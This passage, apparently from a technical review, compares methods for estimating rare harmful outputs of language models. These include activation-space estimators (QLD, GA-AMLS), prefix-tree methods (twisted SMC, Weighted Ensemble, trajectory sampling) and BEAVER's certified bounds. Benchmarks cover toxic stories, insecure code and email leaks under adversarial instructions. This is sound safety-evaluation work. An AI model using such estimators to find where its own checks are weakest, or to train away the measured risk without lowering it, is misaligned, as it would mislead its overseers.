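Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose that a is large only when the last token is "the", b is favourable only when the last token is "of", and each of these tokens has probability 10⁻³. The correlation between the two events is −0.001. No input ends in both words, so the model never outputs the target, but QLD pairs the two states and estimates a probability of 10⁻⁶. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD usually overestimates, most of all for the rarest targets.

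### The missing FORM estimate

The length of the shortest vector also gives a FORM estimate, Φ(−β), with no extra computation. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu report it. Its accuracy is hard to guess, because the shape of the region and the tails of the distribution could cause errors in opposite directions.

This shape makes FORM's estimate too high, as in the earlier case of two required tokens. A convex region lies entirely beyond the plane that touches it at its nearest point, so the probability FORM computes covers the whole region and additional space. The error can be large when there are many competing tokens. If 512 tokens had independent logits with the same normal distribution, each would have the highest logit with probability 1/512. But all would be tied at the average state, so β would be 0 and FORM would give 0.5. The region's flat faces do, however, avoid the curvature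 that makes FORM and SORM unreliable in hundreds of dimensions.

The tails probably make FORM's estimate too low, since several attempts to model internal states or logits as normal have worked poorly. QLD grew out of one such attempt. In Hilton's account, the team first modelled the logits as normal, but a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the data missed the tails. They kept the model's split into two pieces, which turned out to be the useful part.

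Wu and Hilton's simplest baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the logit margin. If the margin has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, the estimated probability of a positive margin is Φ(−6), or about 10⁻⁹. In the benchmark, they replaced Φ with a similar formula whose four parameters were fitted to the known answers on each distribution. It did barely better than the best constant estimate. The fit could have corrected for tails that were too thin by a similar amount for every target, so the margin's mean and standard deviation apparently contain little information about which targets are rarer.

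*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) reports two further attempts from the same project. The first approximated the states at every layer by a normal distribution and calculated each layer's mean and covariance from those of the layer before. It performed poorly because the true states were far from normal, especially for input distributions concentrated on few points. The second kept QLD's split but replaced one of the two sampled parts with a normal distribution. This can give a positive estimate even when no synthetic state comes near the acceptance region, but it did worse than ordinary QLD. It is the published method closest to a FORM estimate from the shortest vector, but it takes the other part from real data and uses the exact acceptance region instead of a plane.

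### Splitting on internal states

Parulekar and Liu replace QLD's recombination with splitting. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), scores states by their logit margin. It uses the state just before the model's final layer normalization. That step rescales the state to a standard size, so states taken before it can move without having to stay at that size.

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D, record the states and whiten them.
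2. Model each of the 512 whitened coordinates as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal one, but extreme values are much more common.
3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded states and compute their margins.
4. Set a threshold that about 40% of the states reach, discard the rest, and copy survivors until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move every state 900 times at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin below the threshold.
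6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches zero, and multiply the surviving shares.

For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, this takes about 23 rounds. Each random move also follows the gradient of the fitted density, not the margin. This gradient pulls states back toward typical values, while the rising threshold forces them toward the target. When Parulekar and Liu used plain random moves instead, the median loss in tuning was 2.1 times as high at the best settings, even with twice as many moves.

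QLD and GA-AMLS both start from recorded states, so neither needs to run the full model again for each target. GA-AMLS still takes about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions, without any correction fitted to the true answers. The symmetric loss is the one used in Parulekar and Liu's comparison of ITGIS and MHIS. The asymmetric loss is the Itakura–Saito loss, changed slightly to keep it finite at zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is 5.9 for an estimate a thousand times too high and 992 for one a thousand times too low.

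| Loss and method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Symmetric, GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Asymmetric, QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Asymmetric, GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS is ahead under the symmetric loss, clearly on two of the three models. It nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model because of the hex distribution, where its loss was 273. On the other seven distributions its loss averaged 19, against 52 for QLD. QLD is ahead under the asymmetric loss because its estimates are usually too high, which that loss hardly penalizes. Someone mainly worried about missing a real risk might therefore prefer QLD, while someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS.

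Neither is accurate by ordinary standards. A symmetric loss of 17 corresponds to an error of about a factor of 110, and a loss of 67 to about a factor of 1,300, although a few very bad estimates can dominate such averages. Repeated runs on the same target agree closely, so the errors come from the fitted distributions rather than from too few samples. QLD looks much worse here than in Wu and Hilton's evaluation because their fit removes any error that all targets share. An estimator that was always a thousand times too high would have almost no loss after the fit.

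Which method is better also depends on how rare the target is. For targets that appeared 5 to 20 times among the 4.3 billion reference inputs, GA-AMLS had a symmetric loss of about 18 on every model, while QLD's was between 95 and 139. GA-AMLS was also better on all three models for targets that appeared 50 to 200 times, where noise in the reference values is at most about 14%, so this noise does not explain its lead. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times (a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ or more), QLD was better on the two deeper models.

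### How much depends on the fitted tails

In tuning, the median loss was 5.12 times as high with a normal distribution as with a Student-t distribution when all other settings were the same. The tuning targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the choice of distribution already mattered for events much more common than the rarest ones.

The effect was most severe on hex. Parulekar and Liu took 12 targets on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. With a normal distribution, this happened for 92% of the targets. With Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails at fewer degrees of freedom, it happened for 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and none at three. On colon and english, the other two distributions in this test, the choice of fitted distribution made little difference. The random moves made states nearly independent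 of their starting points within about 13 moves, and each round had 900, so the fitted distribution is the more likely cause of the low estimates.

QLD also performs poorly on hex. Its asymmetric loss there was about 14,600 on the two-layer model. Overestimates cannot produce a loss that large, so some of its estimates must have been far too low, even though it usually overestimates.

Modelling the coordinates as independent Student-t variables can also make the estimate depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Many matrices A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, and they differ by a rotation of the whitened space. A rotation does not affect β, QLD or a normal distribution, but it does affect a product of Student-t distributions. Suppose that the target wins beyond a plane at distance 6 from the origin, where a normal distribution gives a probability of 10⁻⁹. The Student-t model gives about 9 × 10⁻⁴ if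 the direction to the plane runs along one coordinate axis, and about 2 × 10⁻⁶ if it is spread evenly over all 512 axes. Similarly, β depends on the order of the vocabulary when tokens come from normal variables.

Much of the second figure comes from extra variance. In the published algorithm, each Student-t variable has a variance of 5/3, while the whitened data have a variance of 1. Some of the advantage over a normal distribution may come from the larger variance rather than the shape of the tails.

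A joint Student-t distribution, in which all coordinates tend to be extreme together, does not depend on the rotation. In Parulekar and Liu's test, it reduced the share of very low hex estimates from 8% to zero, a change in one of the 12 targets.

### Does the volume of a region equal the probability of texts landing in it?

All these methods calculate how much of a fitted distribution lies in the acceptance region, but they are meant to estimate the probability that a text from D has its state there. Real texts reach only a scattered set of states, and a smooth density can assign substantial probability to a region that contains none of them. Parulekar and Liu concede that the extreme states their sampler finds may not correspond to any text, and call this a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including QLD. QLD has an additional mismatch because it adds one state's a to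 another's b. The original states are taken after the final layer normalization and all satisfy that step's constraint on size, but the sum may not.

The earlier hash example makes the objection concrete. The target is again a hash that begins with 30 zero bits. Suppose that a network's whitened final state has one coordinate per bit, equal to 1 if the bit is zero and −1 otherwise, and that the target wins when all 30 coordinates exceed a cut-off c. No real state has a coordinate between −1 and 1, so moving c from 0.25 to 0.5 does not change the output for any input. It does move the boundary of the acceptance region, and with it every estimate based on a smooth density or on recombined states:

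| Cut-off c | True probability | Normal distribution, exact region | FORM | QLD with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.085 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0031 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

QLD's estimate happens to be close for c = 0.5 but is 400 times too high for c = 0.25. The a part is proportional to the number of zero bits, and the b part records which bits are zero. The two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, so combining the a part of one hash with the b part of another can produce a state with all 30 coordinates above c, even when neither hash's own state has this property.

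Scattered states do not always cause such errors. If 512 coordinates are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the possible states are the corners of a 512-dimensional cube. There are 2⁵¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ of them, close to the number of 33-token strings. If the target wins when the sum of all coordinates exceeds 6 standard deviations, a normal distribution gives a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the exact value is 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the target wins when a single coordinate exceeds 6, the normal distribution again gives 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the true probability is zero because no coordinate exceeds 1.

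A fitted density only has to match the total probability of the region, so it can be accurate even if none of the states it generates corresponds to a text. A match is plausible when many small features of a text add up to the target's margin, but much less so when a few yes-or-no features decide the outcome, or when D allows few distinct texts, which is where Wu found the states furthest from normal.

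### Estimates without a failing input

The main argument for working in activation space is that input searches return zero when they find no failing string. ARC calls methods like QLD "activation extrapolation" and presents them as a way to handle failures that exist but are intractable to find. The benchmark partly supports this argument, because GA-AMLS and QLD gave usable estimates for many targets on which ITGIS and MHIS returned zero.

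However, a positive estimate is not evidence that a failing input exists, because a smooth density gives some probability to any acceptance region with volume, even if no text can produce the target. The benchmark can't be used to measure how often this happens, because at least a few reference inputs produced each of its targets. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence to be combined with tests on actual inputs.

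Wu and Hilton answer the objection with the SHA-256 model, which shows that an estimate does not require a failing input. The model supports QLD less directly, because the SHA-256 estimate assumes that the hash bits are random, while QLD assumes that a and b are independent. QLD also cannot give a positive estimate below 1/n². With the benchmark's budget, this limit is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far above the probability of matching a full hash. Hilton hopes for methods that use the structure of the intermediate layers, while QLD uses only the last state.

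Activation-space estimates might also help make failures rarer. If an estimate is differentiable, developers could train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, but QLD-like methods would not require any failing input. ARC compares this to latent adversarial training, in which developers search for changes to a model's internal states that cause bad outputs and train the model to withstand them. But if the estimate is poor, training could lower it without lowering the true probability of failure, for instance by moving the boundary through a gap between real states, as c does in the hash example.

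Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate, without sampling, how the distribution of internal states changes from layer to layer in networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Parulekar and Liu report that this can beat plain sampling, including for rare events. The results apply to wide multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, and not to trained language models.

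## Estimation experiments that follow prefixes

Activation-space methods have to approximate the distribution of internal states, but a language model's next-token probabilities are exact. Several methods use them to estimate the probability of rare events from partial responses. Most of the experiments fix the prompt and treat the response as random.

### The tree of prefixes and the prefix value

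The possible responses form a tree because they are generated one token at a time. The root is the empty response, and each possible first token is a branch that splits again for each possible second token. A prefix is a path from the root, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its continuations. Hamming distance and embedding distance have no such link to probability.

The prefix value V(s) is the probability that a response beginning with the prefix s ends in the rare event. At the root it equals p, the probability to be estimated. For a complete response it is 1 or 0. In between, it satisfies

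V(s) = Σ P(a | s) V(sa), summed over all next tokens a,

where P(a | s) is the model's probability for a, and sa is s followed by a. A single token can raise or lower the value, but the average over next tokens equals the current value.

Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. It fails with probability 0.0001 after A and 0.0091 after B. Then V at the root is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001.

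Anyone who knew all the values could draw each token with probability

Q(a | s) = P(a | s) V(sa) / V(s)

These probabilities add up to 1 because of the averaging rule. In the example, A now has probability 0.09 and B has 0.91. Every response drawn this way ends in the rare event, and its importance weight is the product of the ratios P/Q = V(s)/V(sa) along the path. The intermediate values cancel, leaving V(root)/1 = p. A single sample would therefore give p exactly, with no design point and no assumption about the shape of the failure region.

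Computing the ideal values includes solving the original problem, because the value at the root is p itself, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out. Approximate values can still help. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, sample from the unaltered model and assign each prefix a score φ(s), which can be any guess at its value. A complete response has score 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. At each step of a sampled response, they compute the expected change in φ under the next-token probabilities, rather than the actual change, and add these up. The estimate is φ(root) plus the average of these sums. It is unbiased for any fixed φ with finite variance, and has zero variance if φ = V.

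When the event is the appearance of a known phrase, part of the value is easy to compute, because the chance that the phrase starts at the next position is a product of a few next-token probabilities. Re and colleagues tested a method that uses this on 7,647 phrases of one to six words, with 4,000 texts from GPT-2. The standard error was at most 20% of the estimate for 79.7% of the phrases, compared with 11.4% of the phrases when counting occurrences in the same number of texts. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in a reference set of 4 million texts, but the method gave an estimate for all of them. A known phrase in the output is the counterpart of a known trigger pattern in the input, whose probability is also a product.

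### Learned prefix values

For events such as "the story is toxic", no such product exists. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained a network, called a twist function ψ, to approximate the prefix value up to a constant factor. Training raises ψ on prefixes of responses that end in the event and lowers it on prefixes that the current ψ weights too heavily.

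The algorithm extends K partial responses one token at a time, drawing each token with probability proportional to P(a | s) ψ(sa). It weights each partial response by how much its prospects have improved, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. The product of the average weights estimates p. A poor ψ makes this estimate noisy but does not bias it.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The event was a story to which a classifier gave a more than 99% probability of being toxic, and direct sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one. Weighting complete samples from the original model usually found none. Copying promising prefixes eventually gave accurate estimates, and using ψ to help draw the tokens gave accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. When ψ helped draw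 the tokens, copying made no further difference, because the token choices already reflected what ψ had learned.

Training ψ is itself a rare-event problem, because a network sees few examples of success when successes are rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* raises this objection to learned prefix scores in general. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) avoids prefix values by sampling from altered, less safe versions of the model and reweighting the responses.

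### When copying prefixes helps

Splitting can work with inexact prefix values as long as they distinguish better prefixes from worse ones. Its gain depends on when the value rises.

Suppose V starts at 10⁻⁶ and the response has three stages. In each stage, V rises a hundredfold for one prefix in a hundred and drops to zero for the rest, so along a successful response it goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and finally 1. With 30,000 prefixes in each stage, about 300 survive, and copying them restores the number to 30,000 for the next stage. The estimate of each 1/100 factor has a relative error of about 6%, so the product has an error of about 10%. This takes as much computation as generating 30,000 full responses, whereas direct sampling needs 100 million for the same accuracy.

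Now suppose that every unfinished response has a value of 10⁻⁶ and the last token alone determines whether the event occurs. No prefix is better than any other, so it doesn't matter which ones the algorithm copies, and splitting gains nothing over direct sampling. In this special case, the analyst can instead check at the last step which next tokens would complete the event and add up their probabilities, which gives 10⁻⁶ exactly. But this requires checking every token in the vocabulary, and it would not work if the value stayed at 10⁻⁶ only until the last ten tokens.

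Requiring a response's hash to begin with 30 zero bits comes close to this flat case. Splitting does not require a tree of prefixes. Parulekar and Liu apply it to activations, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to a vector of continuous variables.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues avoid both learning a value and changing the model's token probabilities. Their Weighted Ensemble method comes from physics, where researchers have used it since 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It works as follows:

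1. Start N empty responses, each with weight 1/N.
2. Extend all of them to the next checkpoint by ordinary sampling from the model.
3. Sort the prefixes into groups that should have similar prospects of ending in the event.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing prefixes from the group in proportion to their weights, with repetition allowed.
5. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
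6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, complete the responses, and add up the weights of those that end in the event.

If seven of eight prefixes are harmless and one is promising, each group gets four places. Each place in the harmless group has weight 7/32, and each of the four copies of the promising prefix has weight 1/32. The promising branch gets half of all further sampling, but its total weight is still 1/8. Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen.

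The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is σ²/N, with

σ² = Σ (π²/α)(U + W), summed over all checkpoints and groups.

Here π is the probability that the model's own prefixes fall into the group, and α is the share of places the group receives. U measures how much the prefix values will change, on average, before the next checkpoint, and W measures how much they differ within the group. The gain over direct sampling is p(1 − p)/σ². In the three-stage example, groups that separate the values perfectly give a gain of about 2,000. In the flat example, the gain is at most 1. For example, if two groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 but receive equal shares, the method needs 64% more samples than direct sampling.

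Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M with a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. The event was a continuation that a classifier judged toxic, and its reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 samples. They compared grouping the unfinished stories by the classifier's score, at random, and by clusters of the language model's internal states. The clustering method switched to the classifier's score after the eighth checkpoint, when the story contained more evidence.

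| Grouping | Mean estimate | Relative error of the mean | Standard deviation of one run | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial toxicity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.7% | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.8% | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2% | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0% | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
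| Layer 3, latest token | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |

The relative errors are too uncertain to be decisive. The reference comes from 1,048,576 direct samples, of which only about 13 were toxic, so it is uncertain by about 28%. The estimates are averages over 40 runs, and even the best has a standard error of about 25% of the reference. Differences between 1.0% and 4.3% are therefore meaningless, and even the errors of 49.7% and 72.8% could be due to chance.

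The standard deviations are better evidence. A direct estimate from 14,336 samples would have a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, and the gains in the table come from comparing each method's standard deviation with this number. Grouping by the partial score was worse than direct sampling, presumably because the beginning of a story that turns toxic often looks harmless. Two of the three groupings by internal states roughly halved the number of samples needed, and the third did not help. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of one run was about 1.6 times the probability being estimated.

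A gain of 2.16 is far below the 2,000 that perfect groups would give in the three-stage example. The internal states may separate the prefixes only roughly, or the toxicity of these stories may be decided late, in which case no grouping could do much better. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo had a standard deviation of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ in the same test, also worse than direct sampling by this measure.

Weighted Ensemble has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues reused samples aimed at a toxicity threshold of 5 to estimate the probability of exceeding a threshold of 3, an event about seven times as likely. The error of twisted sequential Monte Carlo rose from 7.5% to 60.9%, because its learned distribution rarely produces the milder cases. The three Weighted Ensemble versions that used internal states were within 2.1% of the reference.

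### Trajectory sampling of completions

One can also start from a complete text and change its ending. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* does this by adapting transition path sampling, a method from computational chemistry. Each step cuts the current text at a random point and lets the model write a new continuation. Repeating this gives a random walk that samples from a tilted distribution over whole texts. Because the model writes the new ending, its token probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. For texts of equal length, the walk accepts a new text with probability min(1, exp(θ(s_new − s_old))), where s is the score of a complete text and θ is the strength of the tilt. With θ = 1, it always accepts a text with a higher score, and accepts one that scores 2 lower with probability 0.14.

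Wu and Hilton's MHIS, a random walk over prompts, replaces one token at a time. In coherent text, replacing a single token often makes everything after it improbable. Regenerating the ending avoids this because the new ending always fits the beginning, but it means that changing an early token discards all the text after it.

The experiment used TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, with 100-token continuations of a prompt about a rhinoceros. One of the scores was the Automated Readability Index, which uses word and sentence lengths to estimate the age needed to understand a text. High values are rare in text from a model trained on children's stories. The walks went through ten tilts in each direction, from weak to strong. A standard method for combining samples from several tilted distributions then estimated their normalizing constants and recovered the original probabilities.

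Trajectory sampling and direct sampling each generated just over 400 million tokens. Direct sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty. Trajectory sampling estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and its confidence intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates. The accuracy of its lowest estimates is uncertain because there are no direct samples to check them against. Doubling the number of steps changed some of these estimates by nearly 100%, so according to the paper they are likely to be right to an order of magnitude.

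Many of the least readable rare texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, as in "Trurururu", and the model gave them surprisingly high probabilities. Once the repetition has begun, each further repeat is quite likely, so such text is not a chain of individually unlikely tokens, and the prefix value probably rises early.

Re and colleagues repeated the readability experiment and added learned prefix values to the final estimation step. This reduced the variance by a median of 12%, about as much as adding 900,000 texts to the original 6.68 million would. Averaging over the last token alone reduced it by 8%, so the information from earlier prefixes added little.

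Trajectory sampling needs a score that varies gradually, because a yes-or-no score gives the walk no guidance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* therefore recommends a smoother substitute score for properties that are rarely present. The substitute has to correlate with the failure, but the classifier's partial score apparently did not in the cabinet stories.

### BEAVER: bounds instead of estimates

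*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches the tree without sampling. It keeps a list of unresolved prefixes with their exact probabilities and always takes the most probable one. If that prefix is incomplete, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its one-token continuations, which are added to the list. If it is a complete response, a fixed test determines whether it violates the property.

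At any moment, BEAVER can bound the violation probability with certainty, not just with statistical confidence. The lower bound is the total probability of the violations found so far, and the upper bound adds the probability of everything unresolved. For example, if BEAVER has confirmed violations with a total probability of 0.25 and harmless responses with 0.55, the remaining 0.20 is unresolved, and the violation probability lies between 0.25 and 0.45.

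A prefix is always at least as probable as its continuations, so BEAVER checks complete responses from the most to the least probable. Unless it discards some branches to save memory, the first violation it finds is the most probable one, which is the discrete counterpart of a design point. The unresolved probability measures how much of the answer is still missing.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding prefixes can resolve all those with probability above a chosen tolerance ε in fewer model runs than BEAVER's, because any method has to expand every incomplete prefix above ε and BEAVER expands only those. The theorem limits the probability of each unresolved prefix, but not their total probability. With ε = 0.001, a thousand unresolved prefixes of probability 0.0009 each would together make up 90% of the distribution.

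BEAVER tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if its violation probability was above 10%. With the same limit on model runs, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling verifier on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on insecure code.

The sampling verifier in this comparison had to reach the same certainty, so it could count only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it had seen. An ordinary statistical test would need much less sampling. For Gemma-3-12B, the average violation probability on toxicity was at least 68%. The limit of 2,500 model runs allows about 78 full responses, enough to leave practically no doubt that a rate of 68% is above 10%.

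Rare violations are much harder for BEAVER. To certify that a violation probability is below 10⁻⁹, it must reduce the total unresolved probability below 10⁻⁹, because everything unresolved might be a violation. On toxicity, the average unresolved probability at the end was between 21% and 39%, depending on the model. To save memory, Wadhwa and colleagues also dropped up to 1% of the next-token probability at each expansion and counted it as unresolved, so the first expansion alone could prevent such a certificate.

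The work a full certificate would take depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose each of 32 positions has two possible tokens, and BEAVER has to show that the probability of a violation is below 10⁻⁹. If both tokens are equally likely, there are 4.3 billion responses with a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, and BEAVER has to check all but four of them. If one token has probability 0.99 at every position, BEAVER has to check all responses with up to seven positions that use the other token, about 4.5 million. Ordinary sampling would need about 3 billion responses without a violation to show the same bound with 95% confidence, regardless of predictability.

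BEAVER can sometimes stop early when it finds a violation, for instance when an unfinished program already contains an insecure line that no later text can repair. It cannot stop early on a harmless prefix, because almost any text can still turn harmful, so risk is easier to demonstrate than safety.

### When the prompt comes from a generative model

In Wu and Hilton's problem, the prompt is random and the answer is the model's top token. If a second language model writes the prompts, they also form a tree. The value V(s) is the probability that a prompt beginning with s will, when completed, make the tested model output the target. The averaging rule still holds, Weighted Ensemble remains unbiased, and trajectory sampling can truncate a prompt and use the second model to complete it. If the tested model also samples its response, the prompt and response form one long sequence. A completed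 prompt then has a value between 0 and 1, and the tree continues into the response.

Finding a useful score is harder. The logit margin of a half-written prompt shows whether the tested model would output the target if the prompt ended there, which may be a poor predictor of its output on the finished prompt. The internal states of either model could be used to group the prefixes, but the experiments above do not show which would work better, because none of them draws its prompts from a language model.

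The compute required also differs. One run on a response prefix gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas testing each possible last token of a prompt takes a separate run of the tested model.

BEAVER can compute bounds for each prompt in a random sample. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with 300 combinations of requests and adversarial instructions per task. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations in the email task were risky for every model. But because this method only samples prompts, up to about 1% of them could still be risky even if BEAVER had certified all 300 as safe.

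### When the input tokens are independent

The tree and the prefix value still exist when input tokens are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's distributions, and the value can still climb. In the 15-of-33 example, the value starts at 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. It is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a string with five marked tokens among its first 11, and 0.0028 for one with ten among its first 22. Splitting by the number of marked tokens would work well here.

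The failure that requires the last two tokens to be equal is a flat case because, with equally likely tokens, the value stays at 1/48,262 until the last position. An analyst can take any prefix of 32 tokens and try all 48,262 final tokens within Wu and Hilton's budget. Exactly one of them produces the failure, which gives the exact answer of 1/48,262. But with only that budget, the analyst could not know that other prefixes have the same value.

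In a coherent text, the beginning of a fight scene makes violent words more likely later, so the value can rise long before the event. When tokens are independent, the generator has no internal state that could predict the rest, so early tokens affect the outcome only through the tested model's reaction to the whole string. The tested model does compute an internal state for each prefix, which could be used for grouping, but that state would have to predict the outcome before the model has read the remaining random tokens.

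Left-to-right order is also no longer special, because any order of the positions gives an equally valid tree. Replacing one token leaves the probabilities of all the others unchanged, so a random walk does not need to discard everything after a cut. Replacing single tokens, as in MHIS, suits these inputs better than regenerating endings.
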